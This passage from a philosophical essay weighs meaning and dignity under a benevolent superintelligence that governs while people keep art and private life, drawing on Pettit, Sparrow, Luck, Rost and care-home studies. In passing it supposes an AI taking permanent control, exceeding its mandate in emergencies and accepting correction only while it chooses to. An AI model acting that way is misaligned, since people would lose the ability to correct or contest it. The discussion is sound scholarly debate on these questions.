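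A play about how a family faces a death would therefore count for more than one about a parking dispute, and teaching a child to think for himself would count for a great deal. Ruth can do both, but the AI has taken over political work like Mandela's and can also take over scientific work like Darwin's if it chooses. The highest degrees of meaning that Metz recognises would therefore be out of reach, except perhaps in art.

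In his concession to Metz, as Hammerton reports it, Bostrom goes further and assumes that fully redundant people could produce nothing of value. But being redundant doesn't imply this. If three lifeguards see a swimmer in trouble and one of them pulls him out, she has saved him, even though either of the others would have done it. Her rescue made no difference to whether he lived, but she still brought about something good. Redundant people could do the same unless the machines always acted before they could.

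### Mattering to the world

Wolf thinks people should give up wanting to be important on the scale of the universe, because they can't be. In *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact*, the Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane replies that they might be. His account of importance helps explain the sandbox objection.

On this account, something is important within a domain to the extent that it changes how much value the domain contains, compared with other things there. The playwright Ben Jonson would have been far more important in English literature if Shakespeare had died young, even though Jonson's plays and influence would have been the same. So a person can become less important while their work stays just as good. A superintelligence that entered every field would make everyone less important in this way. But if it keeps out of the town's theatre, Ruth can remain the most important person there.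 Reserving a domain for people protects their importance within it, though they give up importance in any larger domain.

Kahane denies that importance requires power over events, using the example of a device that can move planets in distant galaxies where nothing lives or ever could. Its users would have enormous power, but moving the planets would make nothing better or worse, so it would be as pointless as pushing Sisyphus's stone. Conversely, if Earth holds everything of value in the universe, life here is important on the largest scale even if nobody ever leaves. By the same reasoning, people under the arrangement could be collectively very important without deciding any large question, because their lives would be much of what was good in the world. Their share of that good would fall if the AI also created vast numbers of happy digital minds.

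Pandas can matter in this way too, and it does them little credit. In *Importance, Fame, And Death*, Kahane suggests that importance is worth having for oneself only if one makes a good difference through one's own directed agency. Ruth meets that condition in a small way when she stages a good play, but not merely by being one of the people whose happiness the AI protects.

The same essay distinguishes importance from meaning. Someone who faces hardship bravely and raises a flourishing family lives what Kahane calls "a life of quiet decency". Those who meet her should admire her, but the whole world has no reason to know about her, and it would be much the same without her, though not without all the people like her. Bill Clinton's life may in some ways have become more meaningful since he left the White House, but he is far less important than he was, and we would understand if he felt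 the loss.

This is a serious problem for premise 1. Clinton lost his share in large decisions when he left office, and if his life could gain meaning without it, that share was probably never necessary for meaning. The objector can still say that people reasonably want their existence to matter, and that no amount of happiness satisfies this wish. Kahane agrees, but he also thinks most people should keep such hopes out of mind because they have almost no chance of fulfilling them. The arrangement would take that slight chance away from everyone.

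Samuel Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) gives the objector some support with a different argument. Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He also discusses P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which people become infertile, though nobody dies early. He expects that in either case many people would lose heart. Cancer researchers would see little point in continuing their work, and people might also care less about writing or even reading novels. He concludes that much of what we value depends on the existence of future people we will never meet.

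If he is right, private life depends on something much larger than itself, as the sandbox objection implies. But it depends on humanity continuing, whether or not humans are in charge. The arrangement might protect that continuation better than any human government. Ruth can hope that in three hundred years directors will still be arguing about how to play Lear.

Someone who had given her life to political reform would be in a worse position. Her situation would be a little like the asteroid case, because although people would survive her, none of them would carry on her work once the AI had taken it over.

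### People nobody could replace

In most work, someone who does the job better can take it over, but love doesn't work that way. If a man valued his wife for her wit and would leave her as soon as he met someone wittier, we would doubt that he had loved her. Robert Nozick wrote in *The Examined Life* (1989) that lovers don't look to trade up. Niko Kolodny later explained this by the relationship the two people already have, much as Bostrom does for a parent and child. A newcomer could have all the wife's good qualities and more, but she wouldn't share the couple's history, such as having been with him when his father died.

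A machine could therefore be funnier, kinder and more patient than any human friend without making the friend replaceable. Within love and friendship, such machines would not make people redundant, just as they would not make the grandson who tends a grave redundant.

But someone can be irreplaceable without being useful. A bedridden grandfather may know that nobody could take his place in the family and still hate being unable to help them. Friendships also grow out of practical help, such as moving furniture or sitting up with a sick child, and if machines did all this, new friends would have less shared history. *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, a 2025 essay by the philosopher Harvey Lederman on Scott Aaronson's blog, offers a partial answer. Much of what people do for each other at home meets fairly small needs, so the good they get from helping each other might outweigh the benefit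 of having a robot do it better.

This is little comfort to someone with no family or close friends. Today a lonely man can be a good bus driver who gets hundreds of people to work. Paid work lets people matter to strangers who feel no affection for them. If machines did all the useful work, only people whom others loved would be hard to replace, and an AI can't order people to love someone.

Being irreplaceable to someone also doesn't make a person any less subordinate. Husbands and wives under American slavery were as irreplaceable to each other as any couple, yet an owner could sell either of them to another state. Their love didn't limit his power, and it gave him a worse threat to use against them. A benevolent AI would never do such a thing on purpose, but if it took a child from a good home by mistake, it could offer the parents nothing of equal value. The more love relieves the worry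 about being redundant, the more it matters who has the final say over families.

### Discoveries a machine has already made

Discovery is harder to defend than love, because discoverers usually want to be first. Lederman grew up admiring the polar explorers Roald Amundsen and Robert Falcon Scott. Scott reached the South Pole a month after Amundsen and despaired at having got there "without the reward of priority". Once somebody has seen a place, nobody else can see it first, so discoveries are a limited resource. Machines might make all the remaining discoveries in science and mathematics, and people could then no longer devote their lives to discovery.

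Lederman concludes that being first isn't what matters. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, Fleming's life would be no worse for it, because he saved people from dying and the alien didn't. But this alien kept its penicillin to itself. If it had left a crate of the drug outside Fleming's hospital, he would have had nothing to contribute, and a helpful machine would be more like the alien that shared the drug.

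He accepts that people would lose something in such a world, because he thinks service, meaning work that meets other people's needs, is good in itself. But he thinks love, art and understanding would more than make up for the loss, and that it would be narcissistic to regret the end of disease because it took away your chance to be a hero. He compares his own feelings to the mourning for dying dialects in an Italian valley where his wife's parents live. The dialects have separate words for boiled, dried and seasoned chestnuts. Old people there miss the life that went with these words but don't want to return to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal.

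One of Lederman's regrets is close to a regret about authorship. He says he is no star in his field, but he understands enough of what other thinkers do to feel part of a common effort. If machines did the thinking, he fears he would understand it no better than a cockroach understands us. Like Marta's share in government, his share in human knowledge is a very small part of something large that he can follow. According to Mint's *Zero-sum game?*, a doctoral student in mathematics had the same fear and wrote of a "spiritual crisis" because mathematicians were becoming spectators.

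By then, mathematicians were learning what such a loss is like. In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten major open problems. On 6 October it released 722 papers written by an AI model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 families of problems, though it has since withdrawn some of the papers because of mistakes. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. According to CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’*, the proof is about 250,000 pages long, and mathematicians will need some time to check that it is correct.

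Many mathematicians were distraught by the October papers, for different reasons. Daily Maverick's *Has the kingdom of mathematics fallen?* (2026) collects some of their reactions. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won a Fields Medal in 2022, found that every major open problem he had mentioned in public had been solved. Matt Zaremsky, who had spent four years on one conjecture, compared his group to archaeologists who were patiently uncovering a dinosaur when a rich company dynamited the site and handed them the bones. Tasmin Chu, who is early in her career, said she grieved for the years of quiet thinking she had expected to spend on her problem, not for the answer.

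Zaremsky and Chu valued the search itself, so Suits might tell them, as he might have told Lee Sedol, to carry on without looking up the answers. But Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, remarked that nobody can unhear a spoiler. A search also needs money and other people. Chu had to rewrite a grant proposal due the next week. In *Mathematics Without Mathematicians*, Borretti adds that activities pursued for pleasure depend on the people around them. He still writes programs for fun, but the people who used to discuss the finer points with him now talk about managing AI agents.

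Some of the anger was about who had made the decision. Revue21's *Maths et IA* reports that in September 2026 twenty-five Fields medallists published a letter saying that the aims of AI companies and of mathematicians differ deeply. After the October release, mathematicians complained that OpenAI had neither warned nor consulted them. Tao had already noted, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, that even a rumour of someone's research could set off a huge AI effort to finish it first, and that people might stop sharing their ideas. A slower release, on terms that mathematicians had agreed, would have met much of this complaint but left them just as redundant.

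A person who independently finds what a machine has already found can still discover it in one sense, as Srinivasa Ramanujan's early work shows. Working in India with few and outdated books, he found many theorems that Europeans had already published. G. H. Hardy, who brought him to Cambridge, estimated that about two-thirds of his best Indian work was rediscovery. Nobody thinks this work took less genius because the results were already in print, and in that sense Ramanujan discovered them. But the rediscoveries added nothing to what mathematicians knew, and Hardy thought it a tragedy that Ramanujan's talent had been misdirected in those years.

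Wolf once gave, as a possible example of a meaningless life, a scientist whose life's work becomes useless because someone else announces the breakthrough a few weeks before he would have. This seems harsh but right for someone whose only aim was a cure, and wrong for a mathematician who also wanted to understand why something was true, because he can't get that understanding from an announcement.

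Several mathematicians now say that the purpose of mathematics has always been understanding. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems and proofs the residue of the work and human understanding its product. Tao told a symposium at Stanford that the test of a proof is "whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions", according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026). By this test, the Riemann hypothesis is still largely open for human beings. Anyone who condensed 250,000 pages into fifty that a person could follow would give people an understanding they had never had.

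A machine may soon write the fifty pages as well. Someone would still have to read them, because understanding, like fasting, can't be done by someone else. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said at the same symposium, "You have to do the understanding for yourself". But a reader may not understand a proof as well as someone who struggled to find it. In *Millennium Pastimes*, Alberto takes Tao to hold that the struggle changes the mathematician, and he thinks experts would rather develop one proof themselves than learn ten afterwards. If nobody struggles, the skill may die out. Daniel Litt, another mathematician, told a reporter that human expertise in mathematics might be "totally lost" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

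Lederman agrees that it is good to understand important truths even if someone else found them first, but this doesn't console him, because his training taught him to produce knowledge, not just acquire it. He thinks this may make him an outdated model whose values a later culture will rightly revise. One reader of his essay, a physicist and hobby caver, planned to make caving his life's purpose if AI overtook him. He reasoned that people can still be the first to enter a deep cave, but admitted that this would last only until robots improved.

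### Not being the best

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei argued that a task doesn't become meaningless just because an AI could do it better. Most people aren't the best in the world at anything, and this doesn't seem to trouble them much. He enjoys cycling up mountains even though other people are faster. He thought meaning comes mostly from relationships, and that people who wanted to achieve something could still spend years on a very difficult project. Lederman quotes his suggestion that hunter-gatherers might have thought life without hunting meaningless and expected our well-fed society to have no purpose.

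Some mathematicians already live by this view. Mint's *Is a proof enough if it isn't beautiful?* reports that Richard Borcherds, a Fields medallist, says AI is better than he is at almost everything he does, but expects people to go on doing mathematics as they go on playing chess. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports the opinions of more than twenty mathematicians at their main international congress in July 2026, before the largest releases. Even those who expected machines to surpass them at everything often said this wouldn't change why people want to do mathematics.

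Amodei is right that few people need to be the best. But the second-best surgeon in a city still has patients because the best one can't operate on everybody. A machine that can work in every operating theatre at once leaves her with no patients. Amodei acknowledges that people today can contribute even where others are better, but replies that they also enjoy plenty of things that contribute nothing. That is a good reply for people who cycle for pleasure, but a weaker one for the surgeon, who enjoyed being useful.

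The comparison with hunter-gatherers is also less reassuring about losing control of our future than about losing our work. Their descendants stopped hunting but founded cities, wrote laws and overthrew kings. They found new purposes partly because they, and not some other species, were deciding what came next. No people in history has permanently given up both its old work and its government, so we can't tell from history whether life would be as meaningful afterward.

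Amodei's argument can also be used against the arrangement. If an activity can be worth doing even though a machine would do it better, then the AI's superior judgement doesn't make it pointless for people to govern themselves. Marta was never the best judge of economic policy in her country, and that was no reason for her to stop voting. A bad government can starve a province, whereas a bad painting hurts nobody. That difference is a reason to leave governing to the AI for the sake of the people who would starve, but it doesn't show that governing would mean any less than painting to those who took part in it.

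## Dignity under a kind superior

Marta might agree that her life would mean just as much without a vote and still refuse to give it up, because she thinks no adult should have someone else run her country for her own good. Her complaint is about dignity rather than meaning. People use "dignity" in at least four senses, and the arrangement affects each differently.

### Worth, rank, bearing and self-respect

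Immanuel Kant wrote in 1785 that everything has either a price or a dignity. Something of equal value can replace a thing that has a price, but nothing can replace a person, because her capacity for morality puts her worth above any price. She can't lose this worth however badly others treat her, so the arrangement can't take it from Ruth.

But the AI could violate people's dignity in Kant's sense by trading some lives for others. *Dignity, Rank, and Rights* (Waldron 2009) describes a German law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court held that this violated the passengers' dignity, even if they were going to die anyway. An AI that only added up lives might have ordered the plane shot down. Respecting this kind of dignity limits what the AI may do to people, but doesn't require it to let them vote.

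Waldron prefers an older sense of dignity, the high rank held by dukes and bishops. He thinks modern societies have given that rank to everyone, so that an assault on a beggar is now as grave as an assault on a prince, and the smallest flat is its tenant's castle. The AI could protect people and their homes better than any state has done. But noblemen also claimed a right to be consulted in great affairs of state, and Waldron sees the ordinary vote as that right, extended to tens of millions of people. Under the arrangement, people lose it. Waldron quotes the American judge Learned Hand, who knew that his vote determined nothing but would have disliked living under "a bevy of Platonic guardians", because he would have missed the sense of a common venture.

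Dignity can also mean a way of behaving, as when we say that someone bore her illness with dignity because she kept control of herself and didn't grovel. Kant told his readers to be no man's lackey and to accept no favours they could do without. That advice would be hard to follow under an AI that supplied everything. Still, people have kept their self-control under much worse rulers, and Ruth could too.

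A ruler can make this easier or harder. Waldron thinks that law respects people's self-command when it relies on them to understand the rules and apply them to their own conduct, unlike a farmer who moves cows with a cattle prod. Courts also hear a person's side before deciding her case. The AI could govern Ruth by clear rules, or steer her with small adjustments she never noticed. It might also predict everything she would say at a hearing and skip it. The decision would be the same, but she would have lost the chance to speak for herself.

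In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls called self-respect perhaps the most important of the goods that people want whatever else they want. A person has it when she is sure that her plans are worth carrying out and trusts her ability to carry them out. It helps if others appreciate what she does, and a small circle, such as Ruth's actors and audience, is enough for that.

But Rawls thought people also need a secure public standing. Everyone can be an equal citizen at once, but if standing depended on wealth, one person could rise only by lowering another. He opposed trading equal political liberty for higher incomes because people who accepted less liberty than others would be accepting a publicly inferior position.

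This reason concerns how citizens compare with each other, and under the arrangement no neighbour has a vote that Ruth lacks. The machine is equally far above them all. People don't usually lose their self-respect because a crane can lift more than they can, but a crane, unlike the machine, doesn't make their laws. Rawls also held, as Constant did, that self-government gives ordinary people a higher opinion of their competence. Ruth would lack that benefit even if everyone else did too.

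### The pets of kind owners

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said that computers might take permanent control, and added, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) argues that being kept as pets would be a disaster even if the owners were kind.

He relies on Pettit's account of freedom, in which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when the interferer can choose it at will and nothing forces him to consider the other person's interests as she sees them. A master therefore dominates his slave even if he never gives an order or otherwise interferes. A tax does interfere with citizens, but it doesn't dominate them if they can contest and repeal it.

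Sparrow argues that people would not be free under a friendly superintelligence just because it asked what they wanted before it acted. On this view, citizens are free only if they can also stop their government when it fails to convince them, in the last resort by overthrowing it. People who worry about superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any such attempt. Only its own wishes would then restrain it, so people would be unfree however well it treated them.

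Sparrow adds Pettit's "eyeball test", which free citizens pass if they can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. He expects people to flatter a superintelligence, much as cats and dogs try to please whoever feeds them. This argument is less convincing than the point about power. If the AI's kindness didn't depend on being pleased, flattering it would achieve nothing. People would flatter it only if they doubted its kindness, though they might well doubt it.

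The comparison with pets is also unfair to Ruth in some ways, because a spaniel can't direct a play or tell its owner that he is wrong. But she is like the spaniel in the respect that matters to Sparrow, because the AI could close her theatre tomorrow and she couldn't stop it.

*Digital Domination* (2025), which applies Pettit's definition to AI, refers readers to Ian Carter for the opposite case. Carter thinks that another person's power makes you less free only to the extent that he is likely to use it. By that measure, an AI that was certain never to interfere in the reserved domains would leave Ruth entirely free inside them.

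### Luck's comparison with God

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's argument in three premises:

1. We should want to be free.
2. Anyone who should want freedom should also want to avoid domination.
3. Anyone who should want to avoid domination should hope that no super-AI ever exists, even a friendly one.

Therefore, we should hope that not even a friendly super-AI ever exists.

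Luck then replaces the AI with God, meaning a being at least as powerful, knowing and good as the AI, whether or not it ever intervenes in the world. The same argument implies that we should not want God to exist, which will surprise many people who admire Pettit's idea of freedom.

Luck doesn't object to premise 2, which follows from Pettit's definition of freedom. He tests premise 3 by asking whether Sparrow's reasons for it apply to God, and finds that they all do. A benevolent God could still interfere without our permission, and nobody could overthrow him or look him in the eye as an equal. Sparrow also doubts that a machine incapable of unfriendly desires would be a real agent, but a perfectly good God couldn't have wicked desires either, and most believers consider him an agent. Luck adds that a decent person is still an agent even though she can't form a real desire to torture a child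 for fun.

Anyone who wants God to exist must therefore give up something else, and Luck gives up premise 1. He imagines that people grow decadent on technologies a friendly AI has helped them create, and set out to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. In one future the AI can't act against human interests, and the aliens die. In another it can, and it stops the attack. The second future is better, although its AI dominates people. Luck concludes that we should want as much freedom as we can have while a ruler is still able to interfere when that is right. He calls this optimal freedom, and compares it with Anca Gheaus's view that parents should have only as much power over their children as good care requires.

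The comparison with God won't persuade everyone. Christopher Hitchens, who likened God's rule to life in North Korea, would have readily accepted the anti-religious conclusion. The story of the aliens is harder to reject, but it supports much less than the whole arrangement. It shows that we might want some agent to have the power to prevent an atrocity, but not that this agent should also run the economy and the hospitals. Parents' power over their children ends when the children grow up, and Luck agrees that adults differ from children in ways that matter here. He isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to dominate anyone.

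Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, agrees with Sparrow that a superintelligent ruler would have uncontrolled power over people. Republicans normally respond to domination by reforming institutions, for example by narrowing an official's mandate or replacing him. Rost points out that such reforms don't help when the power comes from the gap in ability itself. Legislators can override a central bank because they understand roughly what it does. With enough patience, a citizen can follow a judge's 200-page opinion, but she might not be able to follow a superintelligence's reasoning even if she could inspect all of it. Rost thinks that Pettit's theory assumes that rulers and subjects have broadly similar minds, and that nobody has yet worked out what it would mean for people to contest decisions they can't understand.

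### A ruler that cannot break its rules

Perhaps rules could remove the domination without making the ruler less capable. Luck quotes a definition by Arnold and Harris, under which power is arbitrary unless effective rules both reliably constrain it and give the people under it control over how the ruler uses it. An AI could meet one of these conditions without the other.

If the AI keeps its rules only because it has decided to, it meets neither, just like a king who has sworn an oath. Rost notes that any superintelligence that accepts correction is accepting limits it could overcome, unless its design prevents it from doing so, and nobody has shown how to design such a capable system that way.

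Suppose somebody made the AI unable to break its rules. Ruth would no longer be at its mercy. But if people couldn't change the rules either, she would live under the will of whoever wrote them. Once the writers were dead, it would be odd to say that anyone dominated her, yet she would have no more control than before.

Binding rules that people could amend, like a constitution, would meet both demands. But people would then control the most important decision, so their freedom would no longer be strictly confined to art, play and private life.

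### What low stakes add

Sparrow's argument would be just as strong if the AI left every decision to people but could take any of them back. Domination therefore can't be what is specifically wrong with confining people to low-stakes matters. Comparing two people under equally powerful superiors is more informative.

Clara and Edith are unmarried women in a country where the law lets a brother overrule anything his unmarried sister decides. Each has a kind brother. Clara's brother lets her paint, keep bees and choose her friends, but he decides where she lives, whom she may marry and what her doctors do. Edith's brother leaves all of these decisions to her. When she gets cancer, she turns down an operation because she would rather have one good year than three bad ones. He argues with her for a week but does not overrule her, and then he drives her to the sea.

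Pettit says domination varies in intensity and in extent. The sisters seem equal in both, since either brother could overrule any of his sister's choices at any time, and the law gives both women the same low rank. Yet Clara seems to have suffered an indignity that Edith hasn't. Clara's brother treats her as someone who can't judge how her own life should go. Edith's brother thinks she has judged badly, but he treats the judgement as hers to make.

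The reason for a restriction seems to matter more here than its size. A restriction becomes an indignity when it expresses a low opinion of someone's ability to run her own life. If Clara had tuberculosis and her brother sent her to a sanatorium so that she wouldn't infect the neighbours' children, she might lose just as much freedom, but he would be implying nothing about that ability.

*When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) imagines a benevolent AI placing all of humanity under a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who supposedly can't make them in their own best interests. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021. She toured and recorded albums while her father and other conservators controlled her money and medical care. In 2021 she told a court that they wouldn't let her have a contraceptive device removed. Whatever artistic freedom she had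 can't have made up for that.

Like Edith, Ruth decides most serious matters in her own life, including whether to marry, what to believe and how to bring up her son. In medicine she is closer to Clara, because the AI decides for her. The AI could correct this by letting competent adults accept or refuse their own treatment, while still making all the historic decisions.

Large public decisions are different because they affect other people. If the AI excludes Ruth from them to protect those whom a mistake would hurt, its reason resembles the one for the sanatorium. An examiner who refuses a short-sighted man a driving licence doesn't demean him. But citizens don't earn the vote by passing a test. On Waldron's view they have it because of their rank, so excluding them would lower their rank even if the AI was right about their judgement. The low stakes of a theatre for history would make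 it an undignified place to be free only if people had no say in the grave matters of their own lives, or if equal rank requires a voice in public affairs.

### The dignity of risk

Protection can demean people even when it leaves them plenty to do. Perske (1972) argued this about people with intellectual disabilities in *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded*, whose title uses the term of the time. Perske, who ran an association in Omaha for children with such disabilities, thought that American institutions had removed nearly every risk from their residents' work, friendships and buildings.

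In one of his stories, Billy, a severely disabled boy of ten, wandered from an institution into the woods in freezing weather. Two teenage residents, Ray and Elmer, asked to join the search. They had to wait while a staff member sought approval, and then they found Billy. The staff realised that about seventy-five other teenagers might have helped too.

Perske had travelled in Sweden and Denmark and seen a different approach. To become full members of a youth club in Stockholm, people with disabilities had to learn to find their own way to its rooms in the city centre. On outings, the leaders might arrange to be "called away" so members had to manage alone. In Örebro, deaf men with intellectual disabilities ran heavy lathes, and the foreman taught them to watch for breakdowns that other workers would hear. Some homes had spiral staircases where a resident could fall and die. Perske concluded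 that there can be "a dehumanizing indignity in safety".

He asked only for a "fair and prudent share" of risk, suited to what each person could do. His evidence came from visits, and he gave no figures for injuries. He said that most of the workers worked safely, as their foremen expected them to, so some may not have.

According to the Institute on Community Integration's *40 Big Ideas*, person-centred planning, which helps disabled people build their own identities and learn from mistakes, has its foundations in such experiences. Carers have since also applied the idea to old age. The blog post *dignity of risk* (2011) describes a frail woman who loves her flat but may fall there, and a young man who enjoys his meals but may choke on them. Their families and clinicians have to ask how much risk is acceptable. The post treats suicidal patients as a harder case.

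In English law, the limit depends on whether a person can make the decision in question. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, carers may not treat someone as incapable merely because she makes an unwise choice. If she can't understand or weigh a particular decision, they must act in her best interests and consider whether something less restrictive would do.

The idea applies only partly to insulation under the arrangement. Perske objected to unequal treatment, such as officials requiring an outside fire escape on a house for disabled people but not on one for a professional's family of the same size. The AI would protect everyone alike, which is no more insulting than having a lifeguard on a public beach. Perske also wanted to prepare people for a dangerous world, but Ruth's world would be dangerous only if the AI failed. Still, he was right that people who never face a serious failure have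 little chance to show courage or discover what they can do, and this would be as true of Ruth as it was of Ray and Elmer.

Billy might have disagreed. If a drone could have found him in four minutes, nobody should have left him in the cold so that two other boys could be brave. Sick children and unlucky swimmers have a stronger claim to safety than the rest of us have to a world that tests us. Respecting the frail woman's choice requires her carers to let her take risks herself, but it doesn't require them to remove her neighbour's handrail. Edith's brother thought he owed his sister that freedom. The AI could likewise let adults refuse protection for themselves, as climbers would in a valley without rescue, while still protecting everyone else.

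### Agreeing to be ruled

People might keep their dignity if they chose the arrangement themselves. Suppose that after years of honest debate, nine in ten voters decide to hand every large decision to the AI permanently. They would have knowingly made the most important decision in history, and nobody could say that a machine had conquered them. Even Sparrow allows that in some circumstances people should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets, though he calls the prospect a threat rather than a promise.

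There may never be such a vote. Rost describes how legislatures could hand over one subject after another because the AI had done so well with the last. The AI might exceed its mandate in an emergency, and voters would probably approve afterwards. It could also keep finding links between the subjects it governed and those it didn't. People might never consent to the overall result, even if they consented to every step.

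Even a clear vote would leave a difficulty, because the decision would be permanent. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a man who sells himself into slavery gives up all future use of his freedom, and so defeats the purpose of letting him choose. The voters give up much less than a slave does, and people make other commitments for life, such as a nun's vows, but a nun can leave the convent. The one voter in ten who said no is worse off still because, unlike the losers of an ordinary election, they cannot hope to win the next one.

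Denmark did something similar in 1660, when representatives of its nobles, clergy and townsmen, meeting in Copenhagen with the city gates closed, made the crown hereditary. The king soon became absolute, and his successors ruled on those terms until 1848. The men of 1660 may have kept some dignity by making this decision themselves, but they couldn't pass it on to a Dane born in 1750. The peasants, who were most of the population, had no part in the decision.

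Rousseau wrote that even if a man could give himself away, he couldn't give away his children. Waldron gives a reason in discussing John Locke's remark that children are not born fully equal but are "born to it", as an heir is born to a title. If the vote is part of the equality children are born to, the founders would be giving away something that already belonged to their children. Defenders of the arrangement can answer that nobody chooses the constitution she is born under. Marta never agreed to hers, but she can campaign to amend it.

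The children might be content. Krook recalls that defenders of American slavery called the slaves happy, and that Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, answered that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. Krook infers that nobody without freedom can be truly happy. That goes too far, since Ruth might be very happy. But people can be content without having consented, and their reports of contentment are poor evidence of consent when their ruler has also educated them.

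Founders who cared about their descendants' dignity could require a new vote every generation and build the AI so that it had to step down if it lost. If Ruth's son voted against the AI and was outvoted, he would be in much the same position as Marta when her party loses. But the vote would give him a real choice only if enough people still knew how to run the courts, hospitals and power stations without the AI.

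## Experiments on small choices, useful work and the vote

Researchers have studied situations that resemble parts of the arrangement, though nobody can put a real town under all of it for fifty years and then ask the townspeople how they would vote. They have let care-home residents make minor decisions, given some refugees work and others the same amount of money without work, taken toys apart as fast as students could build them, and compared people who may vote on many laws with people who may vote on few.

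### A plant and a film night

In 1973 the administrator of a nursing home in Hamden, Connecticut, held separate meetings for the residents of two floors. The administrator told those on the fourth floor that they were responsible for themselves. They could rearrange their rooms, choose a houseplant to look after, and decide which of two evenings to watch a film. The administrator told those on the second floor that the staff were responsible for them. They also got plants and a film, but nurses watered the plants and the staff chose the evening.

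The psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin had planned the meetings. They suspected, as they explain in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), that old people in homes grow frail partly because they live in "a virtually decision-free environment". If so, having decisions to make might help them recover.

Staff rated how happy the residents seemed a week before the meetings and again three weeks after them. According to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, the average rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the fourth floor and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the second. The difference between the two changes was statistically significant, but the ratings covered only 45 people, about half of those the researchers had hoped to include. The researchers also assigned the messages at random to whole floors rather than to individual residents,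 so a cheerful nurse joining the fourth floor that month, or flu on the second, might have produced similar figures.

The study became famous because Rodin and Langer reported in 1977 that 7 of 47 residents on the fourth floor had died in the eighteen months after the meetings, compared with 13 of 44 on the second. Having a plant and a choice of film nights seemed to have halved the residents' death rate.

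A published correction soon weakened this claim. Green (2014), a psychologist writing to an email list for psychology teachers, reports that the test statistic fell from 3.14 to 1.74. If the treatment did nothing, a value as large as the first would arise by chance about once in 600 tries, and one as large as the second about once in 12. Psychologists usually want a result rarer than one in 20, and Green doubts that the journal would have published the corrected one. He calculates that the odds of dying were 2.4 times as high on the second floor, but with only twenty deaths, the true ratio could plausibly lie anywhere from slightly below one to almost seven.

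McKnight's *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?* reports that the correction called for "a more cautious interpretation" of the deaths. When that article appeared, other scholars had cited the study 848 times. The psychologist James Coyne, writing on Science-Based Medicine, thinks any effect on deaths was probably spurious and complains that hardly anyone noticed the correction. Small samples are common in this research. *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence* describes a similar experiment with fourteen residents in each group.

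The safest finding is that some residents seemed happier for a few weeks. This is a reason to leave people reserved domains, but it doesn't tell us whether those domains are enough, because Ruth already makes far more decisions than anyone on the fourth floor did. The residents also remained subordinate, because the administrator who let them choose between film nights could have withdrawn that choice the next week. They were only a little less insulated than before, since a plant might now die if they neglected it.

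### When the visitor stops coming

Another experiment from the same period shows more clearly what can happen when people lose a choice that someone else has given them. In *Effects of Control and Predictability on the Physical and Psychological Well-Being*, Schulz (1976) randomly assigned forty retirement home residents to four groups. Students visited three of the groups over about two months, but not the fourth. Residents in the first group decided when the student came and how long the visit lasted. Those in the second had no say but knew the times in advance, and those in the third got no warning.

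The residents who set the schedule did better on measures of health and mood than those who had surprise visits or none, but those who merely knew the schedule did just as well. In this home at least, residents seem to have benefited from being able to look forward to a visit, whether or not they chose the time. This fits Yudkowsky's idea that people under a much stronger power need stable rules they can plan around. It doesn't support the idea that they also need to write the rules, though with groups of about ten people, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

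Richard Schulz and Barbara Hanusa (1978) checked on the residents two, two and a half and three and a half years after the experiment ended and the students stopped visiting. The groups that had gained most from the visits had since declined sharply, while the others had stayed much the same. Schulz and Hanusa suggested that Langer and Rodin's residents had learned to think of themselves as capable, whereas the residents in their own study owed their improvement to a visitor who later left.

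This evidence is limited, because the residents lost company as well as control, and a few illnesses could account for a decline in groups this small. But it is a reasonable warning about subordination: people who come to depend on a good that someone else can withdraw may end up worse off than if they had never had it. A benevolent AI would presumably not leave after two months, but Ruth could not stop it from leaving.

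### Work, or the same money without it

Researchers have worried about idleness since at least the early 1930s, when Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time, yet they borrowed about half as many library books as before. One woman wanted her factory job back and said, "It's not only for the money". But the villagers had also become very poor, so the researchers couldn't separate the effects of losing work from those of losing wages.

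Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, separated the effects of work from those of pay among 745 Rohingya refugees in three camps in Bangladesh. The refugees had fled massacres in Myanmar, couldn't legally take jobs, and met military checkpoints if they left the camps to look for informal work. The researchers randomly assigned 149 camp blocks to three groups for eight weeks. One group got about $5.30 a week for working roughly three days, two and a half hours a day. Another got the same sum for answering a five-minute weekly survey. A comparison group answered the survey for about sixty cents.

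The workers improved by 0.21 units on an index that combined depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, sociability, and feelings of control and stability. People who got only the money improved by 0.06, which is too little to distinguish from no effect. The severity of the workers' depression fell by 0.24 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 for Rohingya mothers who received weekly counselling for a year in a separate trial. The workers also did better on memory and arithmetic tests, which makes it less likely that they reported feeling better only to please the interviewers.

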